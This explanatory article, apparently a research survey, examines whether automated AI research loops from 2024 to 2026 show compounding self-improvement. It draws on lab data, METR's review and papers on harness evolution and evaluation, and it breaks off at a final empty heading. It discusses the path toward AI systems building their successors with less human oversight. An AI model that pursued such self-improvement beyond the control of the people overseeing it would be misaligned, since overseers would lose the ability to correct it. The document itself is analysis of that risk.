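# Whether automated AI research systems from 2024 to 2026 show compounding self-improvement

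## What compounding self-improvement would mean

An automated AI research system is a program that uses language models to propose changes to AI code, data or models, runs experiments to test the changes and keeps the ones that score well. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers built such systems to find better algorithms, rewrite the code of AI agents (sometimes the system's own code), train other models and write research papers. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from those three years, and 74% of them date from 2026.

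In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines. He concluded that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps produce a better version of itself, which then helps produce the next. Compounding is a stronger condition, which requires an improved system to get more improvement from the same resources than its predecessor did. A system could improve a hundred times without compounding if every gain took as many resources as the one before.

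### How an automated research loop works

*autoresearch*, a small repository that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in March 2026, is about the simplest working example. An AI agent edits a script that trains a small language model on a single graphics processor, trains the model for five minutes, and checks a score for how well it predicts text outside its training data. The agent keeps the edit if the score improves and discards it otherwise, then tries another. It runs about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 in a night. The agent may change the model's architecture, the optimizer or the batch size, but not the code that prepares the data and computes the score. A person writes the agent's instructions.

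A round is one pass of proposing a change, testing it, and accepting or rejecting it. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a more disciplined version, in which the agent changes one variable at a time and writes down its reasons, the relevant literature and the compute budget before each run. (Compute is the processing power available for experiments, training and running models.) If a change beats the best version so far, it becomes the new baseline. Otherwise, the agent reverts it.

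Such a loop depends on its evaluator, which is the test suite, benchmark score, second model or person used to judge whether one version is better than another. Most loops use targets that a machine can check. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) counted 45 self-improving systems and found that 69% relied on a target such as a test suite, an answer key or a numerical objective.

Loops differ more in what they change. Some work on a separate program, as Karpathy's does. Others rewrite the harness, the code around a language model that controls its prompts, tools, memory and search. Others update the model's weights, for instance by training it on data it generated, or carry out the whole research process, from choosing a hypothesis to writing the paper. What a loop changes determines how a gain could feed back. A faster program helps the agent that wrote it only if someone uses that program to build or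 run the agent. A better harness takes effect on the next task, but updating the weights requires a training run first.

When the target is itself an agent, there are two loops, one inside the other. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, AIDE², from the company Weco AI. In the inner loop, a research agent receives existing code, a score to raise and a fixed sum of money for model tokens and experiments. It edits the code until the money runs out, then submits one solution. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the code and grades of earlier research agents and rewrites the best one so far. The rewritten agent attempts the same set of tasks, and its grade is the average score of its solutions on private data that it never sees. It becomes the new starting point only if its grade beats that of the agent it was rewritten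 from. The language models stay the same, so any gain comes from the harness.

### Four claims under one name

Discussions of self-improving AI often run together four claims that need different evidence:

1. AI improves some piece of AI technology.
2. A system improves itself repeatedly and keeps the gains.
3. The improved system is a better improver than the version it replaced.
4. That advantage outweighs the rising difficulty of further progress.

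Only the last two concern compounding.

Karpathy's loop supports only the claim that AI improves AI technology. The agent may produce a better small model overnight, but the agent itself stays the same.

For self-improvement to repeat, each round has to start from the version accepted in the last one. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, set out four conditions for this: a target system that can be inspected and edited, an AI-driven process that proposes the edits, selection by results on an external task, and continuation from the versions that survive. The closest match they find is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that studies logs of its own benchmark attempts, edits its own code and adds each working descendant to an archive from which later parents are chosen. The underlying model's weights and the procedure that runs the archive stay fixed. A system could meet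 all four conditions even if its later versions were no better at finding improvements than the first.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of recursive self-improvement, following a 2015 classification by Roman Yampolskiy. The weak kind raises performance inside a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns, while the strong kind raises the ability to improve. The paper adds that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong kind. One reason is that, according to *MetaRSI / RSI2*, the procedure that makes the improvements is almost always a fixed program. In AIDE², for example, a human-built agent drove the outer loop throughout the main run, so even good rewrites accepted in that run cannot show that the rewritten agents are better improvers. Srikanth and colleagues examined that question in a separate ignition test, which put an improved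 agent in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the agent it would replace. The result was inconclusive.

A system that rewrites its own improvement procedure meets only a structural condition. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) reports that Duan and colleagues distinguish passing a changed procedure on to later generations from showing, with comparable budgets and independent assessment, that those generations are better.

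*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) gives the most exact definition of the comparison. A round shows positive recursive gain when it meets two conditions. First, the system helped produce its successor, meaning that changing some part of the system would have changed how the successor was produced. Second, the successor can make a comparable further improvement with less work than its predecessor needed, or a larger one with the same work and information. Sunehag reserves "recursive improvement" for a chain of such gains over several generations, with the evaluator, the system boundary and the rule for counting work held fixed.

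The word "further" matters because Sunehag measures each improvement from the level of the system that makes it. A fixed target gets easier to reach as the starting point rises, so an agent that begins at 74 points will reach 75 in fewer steps than one that begins at 60, even if it is no better at making improvements. A successor measured from its own level has to do better than its producer at improvements that may be harder to make, so the definition covers the fourth claim as well as the third. The definition also limits how often an improvement of a given size can get faster. If it takes 1,000 steps, that number can fall at most 999 times, because it must be a whole number. A longer chain of gains has to come from larger improvements or from a change in the information supplied.

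The difficulty described in the fourth claim is well documented outside AI. Sunehag cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research effort was rising while research productivity was falling across a range of industries, products and firms. A better improver may therefore still make smaller gains than its predecessor. Economists use a growth equation to express how the improver's ability and the difficulty of further gains offset each other.

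Some sources define recursive self-improvement differently. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, a point the company says it has not reached. Chen and colleagues use "open-ended" recursive self-improvement for a system that also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement, with no fixed external anchor. Autonomy and compounding can each occur without the other. Human researchers could compound their gains with AI help, and a fully autonomous loop could stop producing gains after three rounds.

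### The ratio between successive gains

The total gain from a self-improvement loop depends heavily on how each round's gain compares with the one before. Suppose the first round raises a score by 10 points, every round has the same budget, and each later gain is *r* times the previous one. After *n* rounds the total gain is 10(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r), or 10*n* when *r* is 1.

| Ratio *r* | Gains in the first four rounds | Total after ten rounds | Long run |
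|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | 19.98 | never passes 20 |
| 1 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 100 | steady growth |
| 1.2 | 10, 12, 14.4, 17.28 | about 260 | accelerating growth |

All three loops improve in every round, so each would support the claim that a system improves itself repeatedly, but only the loop with *r* = 1.2 compounds.

The ratio rises as the improver becomes more skilful and falls as the problems get harder, so it can be 0.9 even when the improver is getting better. On a benchmark that ends at 100%, gains in points must eventually shrink for any system, which is a reason to prefer Sunehag's measure, the work needed for a comparable step.

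*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares an AI that uses its abilities to improve itself to a nuclear pile, where *k* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. It describes three cases. If *k* is below 1, the process fizzles out because search spaces are vast and the easy discoveries are made first. If *k* is slightly above 1, the process grows much as the world economy has, and if *k* is far above 1, it explodes.

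The speed of growth depends on the length of each round as well as on the ratio *k*. The first human-made chain reaction, in the 1942 pile, had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled every two minutes, because a small share of its neutrons came late. If prompt neutrons alone had produced the same *k*, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Progress per week can accelerate even when *r* is below 1, if the rounds get shorter. For example, if *r* is 0.9, the first round gains 10 points, and the rounds last eight, four, two and one weeks, the gains shrink from 10 points to 9, 8.1 and 7.3, but progress per week rises from 1.25 points to 2.25, 4.05 and 7.3. The total gain would still never pass 100 points, and the rounds cannot keep halving once they are as short as the experiments inside them.

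Sunehag describes how an AI laboratory could release models faster even as the total work behind each one grows. Agents take over coding and inspecting results, so each advance takes fewer researcher hours but more computation. If researchers' time was the bottleneck, the next model arrives sooner. Faster releases are therefore weak evidence of compounding unless someone also measures the total human and machine work behind each advance.

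### What a test has to control

A convincing test needs an equal budget for every version, held-out tasks, several rounds, repeated runs and a strong human-built baseline.

The first thing to control is the budget, because a version that spends twice as much on experiments may score higher without being any better at research. AIDE² gives every research agent the same budget per task. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, calls for a stricter limit on the cumulative budget across all rounds. The main AIDE² run tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the per-task budget does not include the cost of that search.

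Held-out tasks are tasks whose content and scores the system never sees while it is improving. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured what happens without them. They had a language model revise a machine-learning program for 200 rounds, scoring up to eight candidates a round on the same evaluation set. They then estimated the true effect of the accepted changes on 50,000 fresh examples. Under the worst of the usual acceptance rules, 20.7% of the accepted changes were not improvements. Such changes get accepted because picking the best of several candidates favours lucky ones, more rounds bring more chances of a mistake, and later proposals adapt to the quirks of the evaluation set.

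The remedy, REUSE, gives the proposing model only a pass or fail result for each change and requires stronger evidence as the rounds progress. It accepted no false improvements. However, the smallest gain it can reliably detect grows over the run. Quadrupling the number of test tasks halves this minimum. Real gains are especially hard to detect in a loop with *r* below 1, because they shrink as the minimum grows.

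Several rounds are necessary because two gains give only one ratio, and that ratio is noisy. After three rounds in the example above, a loop with *r* = 0.9 has gained 27.1 points and a loop with *r* = 1.1 has gained 33.1, a gap that ordinary variation between runs could easily hide. *Third Eye* (2026) similarly recommends that evaluators report results after both the first and second updates, with the unchanged parent for comparison, because the current score doesn't show how the next update will go.

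AIDE² accepted seven rewrites in its main run, but two and four in two further complete runs, so a single run is a poor guide to what the method usually does.

The baseline matters because many loops start from something deliberately simple. In the main AIDE² run, the best grade on the tasks used for selection rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749, so about three fifths of the rise only brought the system level with what people had already built. The rest is more interesting because it went beyond that, but it can be measured only by comparison with the human-built agent.

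### Three views

Some researchers hold that compounding has begun, drawing on data from inside the AI companies, where Anthropic reports that AI is already accelerating AI development. Chen and colleagues hold that today's loops are bounded because nearly all of them improve a system against a fixed external evaluator and so run into limits of evidence and compute. Others hold that acceleration depends on quantities researchers can measure, such as the supply of compute and the pace at which research gets harder. They use simple economic models of the kind that METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier AI systems, discusses in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

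## The case that compounding has begun, from data inside the labs

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. AI now does much of this incremental work, and each new model can do more of it. If that helps a company build the next model sooner, compounding has already begun, even with people in charge.

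Anthropic thinks there would be "compounding acceleration" even if Claude, its family of models, never learned to judge which problems are worth pursuing. In this conservative case, researchers would spend most of their time choosing directions while Claude did everything else, so each researcher would direct far more work than before. In the company's less conservative case, models eventually acquire research judgement, as they have other skills they once lacked.

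The conservative case also requires later models to keep increasing the amount of work each researcher can steer, and to do so faster than research gets harder. If Claude lets each researcher steer ten times as much work and later models don't raise that number, progress speeds up only once. The companies have published a lot of evidence that AI does a growing share of the work, but much less on whether progress is getting faster as a result, and the figures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on that question differ.

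### Who expects what, and when

OpenAI has set the most specific target, which is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report, the company said it had reached its earlier goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) described the automated researcher as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. OpenAI still wants humans to supervise it, and says it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

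Anthropic describes three possible futures: progress stalls, AI does most of the development while people set directions and judge results, or AI takes over the whole process. It thinks a stall is unlikely and expects the second, though it calls full automation plausible. It gives no date for a model that builds its own successor, but says that in 2027 AI could do tasks that take a person weeks.

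Some commentators expect faster change. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that within a year or two the effective workforce of each leading American lab would grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, with AI making up the vast majority. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quoted an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to automating it fully by the end of that year. Both forecasts extend recent trends, so they hold only if no new bottleneck slows research.

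One Anthropic employee said that people come up with the ideas, while models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times as fast as before. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), one OpenAI researcher had no confidence that people would stay better at generating ideas for long. Others at OpenAI complained that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop", which people have to check closely before anyone runs it at scale.

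### How much of Anthropic's work Claude does

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into production, up from the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic counts only the lines its records attribute to Claude. This probably understates Claude's share, because the records have gaps and because ordinary code-generating software wrote some of the remaining lines.

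The typical engineer also merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The number was flat from 2021 to 2024, rose in 2025 when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 when models began to work alone for longer. That timing makes AI the obvious cause. But a line count measures quantity, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

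Part of the difference is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years to do it. However, Anthropic had put off this kind of cleanup because other work mattered more, so four years of it are worth less to the company than the same amount of higher-priority work.

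Anthropic estimated productivity more directly in March 2026 by polling 130 employees from its research teams. It asked how much they produced with the model Claude Mythos Preview compared with no AI, on projects they would have been working on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR's research has shown that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR also concluded that the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report gave little evidence about the level of risk, because of its sample size, the granularity and framing of its questions, and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

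Staff estimates of their own productivity have risen steeply since then. In informal Slack polls, staff using Anthropic's best internal model in October estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* noted that this was double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers, and making individuals faster doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

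Anthropic has also tested its models on research tasks. In one, each new model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The task stayed the same, so the models got much better at it. But the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup of real training runs. The test also sets a fixed goal that a machine can check, as Karpathy's *autoresearch* does, so it doesn't measure how well a model chooses what to work on.

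To measure judgement, Anthropic reviewed real sessions in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and had them propose a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. It chose the proposal from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, in 51% of cases, and the proposal from Mythos Preview in 64%.

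Anthropic deliberately chose moments at which its researchers had gone wrong, so those percentages don't mean that Claude now has better judgement than they do. When the company ran the same test on 127 moments at which the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is more informative, but it amounts to about 17 more moments out of 129, and the judge was from the same family as the models it judged.

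Claude also graded work by Claude models on a broader measure of success, which counted a coding session as successful if the agent clearly completed the user's task without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic notes that changes in what people ask for can move this rate in the short term. Over six months, people may also have learned which problems Claude can handle and how to describe them.

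### How much OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's September report mainly covered how much its researchers use agents. In mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. Infobae reported that by October each researcher was running 5.7 agent-workdays a day, about 11 times as many as in May. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reported that the typical research employee's agent output grew 124-fold between December and the September report.

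An agent-workday measures only time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment adds as much to the total as one that succeeds. Spending also rose. At OpenAI's customer prices, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. For a researcher at the 90th percentile, the daily figure rose from more than $7,000 to $23,000. A fourfold rise in spending over about two months is evidence of compounding only if progress rose even faster.

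The number of experiments is a more relevant measure. In August 2026, each researcher who ran experiments ran more of them than in any month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. Researchers were using Codex, the company's coding agent, more than before, but they also had much more compute, as OpenAI itself notes. The count alone can't separate the effects of the two.

Researchers still had to help with the longer tasks. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent had succeeded. In the six months to July, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, published in November, estimated how often agents completed tasks on their own. Between March and October, that rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four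 hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

These averages cover very different kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those for launching them, and 25% of those for writing the code that serves models to users. The company warns that researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over. If they have learned to delegate the jobs that agents do well, the success rate could rise without the models improving. If they have begun to delegate harder work of the same length, the success rate would understate the improvement.

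OpenAI also asked research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. These answers imply a much smaller benefit than the self-estimates at Anthropic. If output were proportional to headcount, being willing to lose 40% of a team would imply that the agents multiply its output by about 1.7 (1/0.6). Doubling a team usually less than doubles its output, so the implied benefit would be smaller still. The choice is hypothetical, but it makes staff weigh the agents against something they know well.

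People still supply most of the important ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, researchers working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited every core idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. In the September data, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote.

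OpenAI calls its figures indicators of recursive self-improvement and wants the law to require AI companies to publish such indicators. The November report groups these separate measures into the inputs, process, and outputs of research. Agent-workdays measure an input, and task success measures part of the process. Neither measures how much a new model shortens the time to the next one. That requires a measure of output, for which OpenAI uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI developed to combine many benchmark results into a single score.

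### From faster work to faster progress

When one part of a process gets faster, the remaining parts limit how much faster the whole process can get. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole job gets 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. For example, if coding takes half of an engineer's time and AI makes it eight times faster, the whole job gets only 1.8 times faster. Even instant coding could at most double the job's speed. Human review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more code. OpenAI likewise expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its figures for agents and experiments.

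Amdahl's law assumes that a job needs each kind of work in fixed proportions. The gain is larger if people can use abundant code in place of something scarcer, for instance by building a tool to replace a manual analysis. Economists often model this by multiplying the inputs together, each raised to a power that reflects its importance. If code and other work are equally important, eight times as much code multiplies output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. In a note, METR also starts from Anthropic's eightfold figure and argues that AI plausibly more than doubles what Anthropic's researchers can do.

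Whether progress itself has sped up is a separate question that requires measuring the models. Anthropic cites METR's work on time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the software tasks that it can complete half the time. Horizons used to double every seven months and now double roughly every four. Anthropic's three examples don't show that acceleration by themselves. Its models' horizon grew about 22-fold in the first year, from four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half, and eightfold in the second, to 12 hours. Three models are too few to overturn a trend fitted to many, but they show how much the result depends on which models one picks.

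The best evidence of acceleration comes from METR's review of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and conducted about 15 staff interviews. It found, as quoted by Mowshowitz, that Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also judged overall that the pace had roughly doubled on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

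METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported METR's estimate, again with a lot of uncertainty, that AI use accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace about 1.7 times. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

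The result changed the views of people who had expected less acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in its own safety policy. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found Anthropic's public August risk report had understated the acceleration under way at the time.

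There are still good reasons to be cautious about the size of the effect. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in research as a whole. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look fast. The result also relies on unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz grants that someone looking only at released models could argue for a single jump when Mythos arrived and no other change in the rate. Anthropic's estimate, in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7 times, and METR's was higher because it included newer models.

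Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to verify. He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup could give other developers a road map. He agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but said the exact amount is hard to determine.

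Even if the estimate is right, a doubled pace could be a one-off gain from adopting coding agents, in which case Anthropic's progress would stay at twice the old rate. Under compounding, the multiple would keep growing as each model improved on the last, without a matching rise in resources. METR found that AI's contribution to the acceleration grew over time, and that nothing in algorithms, compute or data looked likely to block further progress in the next 12 months. Both findings favour compounding, but METR's view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the review, and it isn't confident in its conclusion about them. It also found that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people and not yet through fully autonomous contributions.

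### Google DeepMind's contrary finding

Google DeepMind looked for a similar speedup in its own AI research and development and found "no significant end-to-end acceleration," according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on a model from October. Google said AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved.

According to press accounts of the report, Google tracked an index built from 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 a month before April 2026 and by 0.118 a month afterwards, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

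OpenAI's version of the Epoch index also shows a modest change. The Russian technology site iXBT reported that frontier models had gained 16.4 points a year on it since August 2025 (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026). Epoch AI's own estimate was 14 points a year since late 2024.

| Company | Recent pace as a multiple of the comparison pace | Main weakness of the comparison |
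|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.9 | Relies on unreleased models and heavily redacted evidence |
| Google DeepMind | about 1.3 | Covers only a few months after the change, and the difference could be chance |
| OpenAI | about 1.2 | Sets one organisation's estimate against another's, over overlapping periods |

Each company uses a different index, so the multiples aren't strictly comparable, but the companies' results seem to differ less than their conclusions do. Google's central estimate is a rise of about 30%, which is also the low end of the range that METR considered plausible for Anthropic. A statistically insignificant difference is compatible with no acceleration, but it doesn't rule out a substantial one, especially over so short a period. Anthropic may also have benefited more from AI than its rivals, or benefited earlier.

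Ramez Naam doubts that benchmark indexes are the right place to look. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he used OpenAI's and Google's data on everyday research work, which is messier than benchmark tasks. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than forecasters had predicted by extending METR's time-horizon trend. This seriously undermines forecasts that treat a benchmark task as equivalent to a real task of the same length. It is weaker evidence against acceleration, because agents' abilities at real work can grow faster than before and still fall short of a very steep forecast.

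Google's leaders have spoken about self-improvement in stronger terms than its safety report does. Sergey Brin, the company's co-founder, has said that it is driving gains. In an interview that The News International reported in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called it a major factor in the lab's recent progress. Timing may explain some of the difference, since Kavukcuoglu was speaking more than a month after the report on Argon and may have had newer models in mind. Some of it comes from different definitions of self-improvement. Kavukcuoglu was talking about AI helping to build its successors, which can happen while people steer 88% of code changes, whereas the report assessed whether the whole process had become faster.

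Kavukcuoglu and the safety team could also both be right about the same models if research is getting harder. Suppose each point on Google's index takes 1.3 times as much work as it did a year ago, and AI lets the same staff do 1.3 times as much work. The index would rise at its old pace, so the safety team could fairly report no acceleration. Without AI, the index would have risen about 23% more slowly, so Kavukcuoglu could fairly call AI a major factor. The loop would not be compounding, because better models would only offset the harder problems.

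## The case that today's loops are bounded

Someone can accept that AI now does much of the work in AI research and still doubt that the improvements compound. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that some observers see this work as the early stages of Good's feedback loop, while others see fairly ordinary tools in a process that people still direct.

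Sceptics argue that today's loops are limited by the score they optimise, which people choose, and by the language model they use. Loops that rewrite an agent's harness usually leave the model's weights fixed, so they can only draw on abilities the model already has. To go further, a loop needs outside information, such as experimental results, correct answers or human judgement. If the score, the model and the supply of information all stay fixed, sceptics expect the model to run out of useful changes to find. Gains would then shrink towards zero, as they do in other kinds of optimisation, and the ratio between successive gains, *r*, would stay below 1.

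The argument is strong for a single loop running on its own, but much weaker for an AI company, which can change the score, replace the model and run new experiments.

### Who chooses the goal

Chen and colleagues sorted their 1,250 papers by what the system improves. In 393, the system improves how it behaves in use, for example by revising its answers or its harness. In 340, it updates its own weights in a training phase. Another 318 cover improving the evaluator, and 139 cover automating the research process. The remaining 60 deal with theory, limits and safety.

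They also looked at how much each system runs without people. In some systems, a person reviews every change. In a fully closed loop, the system proposes, checks and applies its own changes with no human review. Nearly all the papers describe something in between, where an automatic signal such as a test result guides the improvement, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. Closed loops are rare in every category. They matter most where a system also rewrites its own definition of "better", which is where Chen and colleagues place open-ended self-improvement.

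These counts cover only published research, so they include work inside AI companies only if the companies publish it. One person classified the papers, partly with keyword rules. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a review from the policy research organisation RAND, reports that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. It also reports that the companies don't systematically disclose how much of their research AI does, how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of their models' improvement comes from AI's ideas. An undisclosed system could therefore be more advanced, but OpenAI's reports give no sign of one, and researchers in those reports still credit people with most of the core ideas.

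Some researchers have started to let agents choose more of what to improve. *RSI-Env* (2026), a test environment published in November, includes a task in which an agent chooses which of its abilities to improve and finds its own evidence of progress. The agent can retrain its model, change its harness, or both. People still set the overall objective, which is to become more capable without losing existing abilities. The environment's automatic checks show only that a replacement runs, so the agent needs its own tests to show that the replacement is better.

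A system can keep improving even when people chose its goal. AI companies have trained successive generations of language models to predict text, and the models kept gaining abilities under the same objective. A fixed score limits improvement when a system nears the maximum, or when it raises the score without getting better at what people care about.

### What a fixed model allows

In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), one unchanged language model played games, rewrote the harness it used to play them, and rewrote its strategy for rewriting the harness. It improved a lot at games already within its reach, such as TextWorld and Crafter, and little or not at all at harder ones, such as NetHack. The paper concludes that self-improving agents are "a mechanism for systematically extracting additional capability from existing models" rather than a replacement for stronger models.

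The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes between making an agent more reliable at tasks it can already solve and enabling it to solve new ones. A better harness might raise an agent's success rate on one task from 20% to 80% but leave its success rate on another at zero.

In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the limit. They gave small language models travel-planning tasks that a program can score, and had a larger model, Kimi K3, propose changes to the harness over several rounds. On 72 held-out tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.16 to 0.30, and a 9-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.32 to 0.44.

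The score is the share of tasks on which the agent delivers a plan, multiplied by the average quality of those plans. On the development tasks, the smaller model initially delivered a plan 59% of the time with an average quality of 0.266, for a score of about 0.16. The new harness kept the agent from getting stuck repeating itself in many runs, which raised the delivery rate to 88%. Average quality also rose to 0.332, apparently because the agent was now delivering plans for different tasks. At that quality, delivering a plan on every task would have raised the score only from 0.29 to 0.33. Any gain beyond that had to come from better plans, but the share of attempts that ended in a poor plan had grown from 10% to 28%, because runs that used to get stuck now ended in poor plans.

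Changing the weights got past this limit. Tian and colleagues trained each model on its own best attempts with the improved harness. The smaller model's held-out score rose to 0.38, more than double its starting score. In the larger model, poor plans fell from about a quarter of attempts to roughly one in 20. So the fixed weights were a limit, but the model's own work contained enough information to raise it once a scoring program had picked out the good attempts. The loop's design also partly contributed to the ceiling, because the evidence given to Kimi K3 never broke down the reasons plans scored badly.

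Many other loops change weights too, including those in the 340 training papers that Chen and colleagues found. Chen and colleagues also describe A-Evolve-Training, which retrained a 30-billion-parameter model for four rounds without human involvement, though people had set the objective.

Researchers often freeze the model, which *DarwinX* (2026) calls "a methodological control", so that any gain must come from the harness. Outside an experiment, a company can replace the model as soon as it has a better one. *StarHarness* (2026) tested whether a harness still helps after such a change by developing one with GPT-5.4 and running it unmodified on other models, including the newer GPT-5.5. On ITBench, a set of IT operations tasks, the harness raised GPT-5.4's score from 40% to 75% and GPT-5.5's from 50.8% to 78.7%.

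GPT-5.5, the newer model, gained fewer points from the harness than GPT-5.4, but it also had less room to improve. The harness removed 58% of GPT-5.4's failures on ITBench and 57% of GPT-5.5's. On AutomationBench, the figures were 61% and 63%. GPT-5.5 benefited clearly less only on EnterpriseOps-Gym, where it ran with a higher reasoning setting. There, the harness removed 27% of GPT-5.4's failures and 17% of GPT-5.5's.

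Much of a loop's gains with one model can therefore carry over to the next, so the first model's limit isn't permanent. But in this experiment the harness didn't help build GPT-5.5, so the gains accumulated without compounding. They would compound only if the improved agent helped produce the next model, as AI companies report their coding agents do.

### Information from outside the loop

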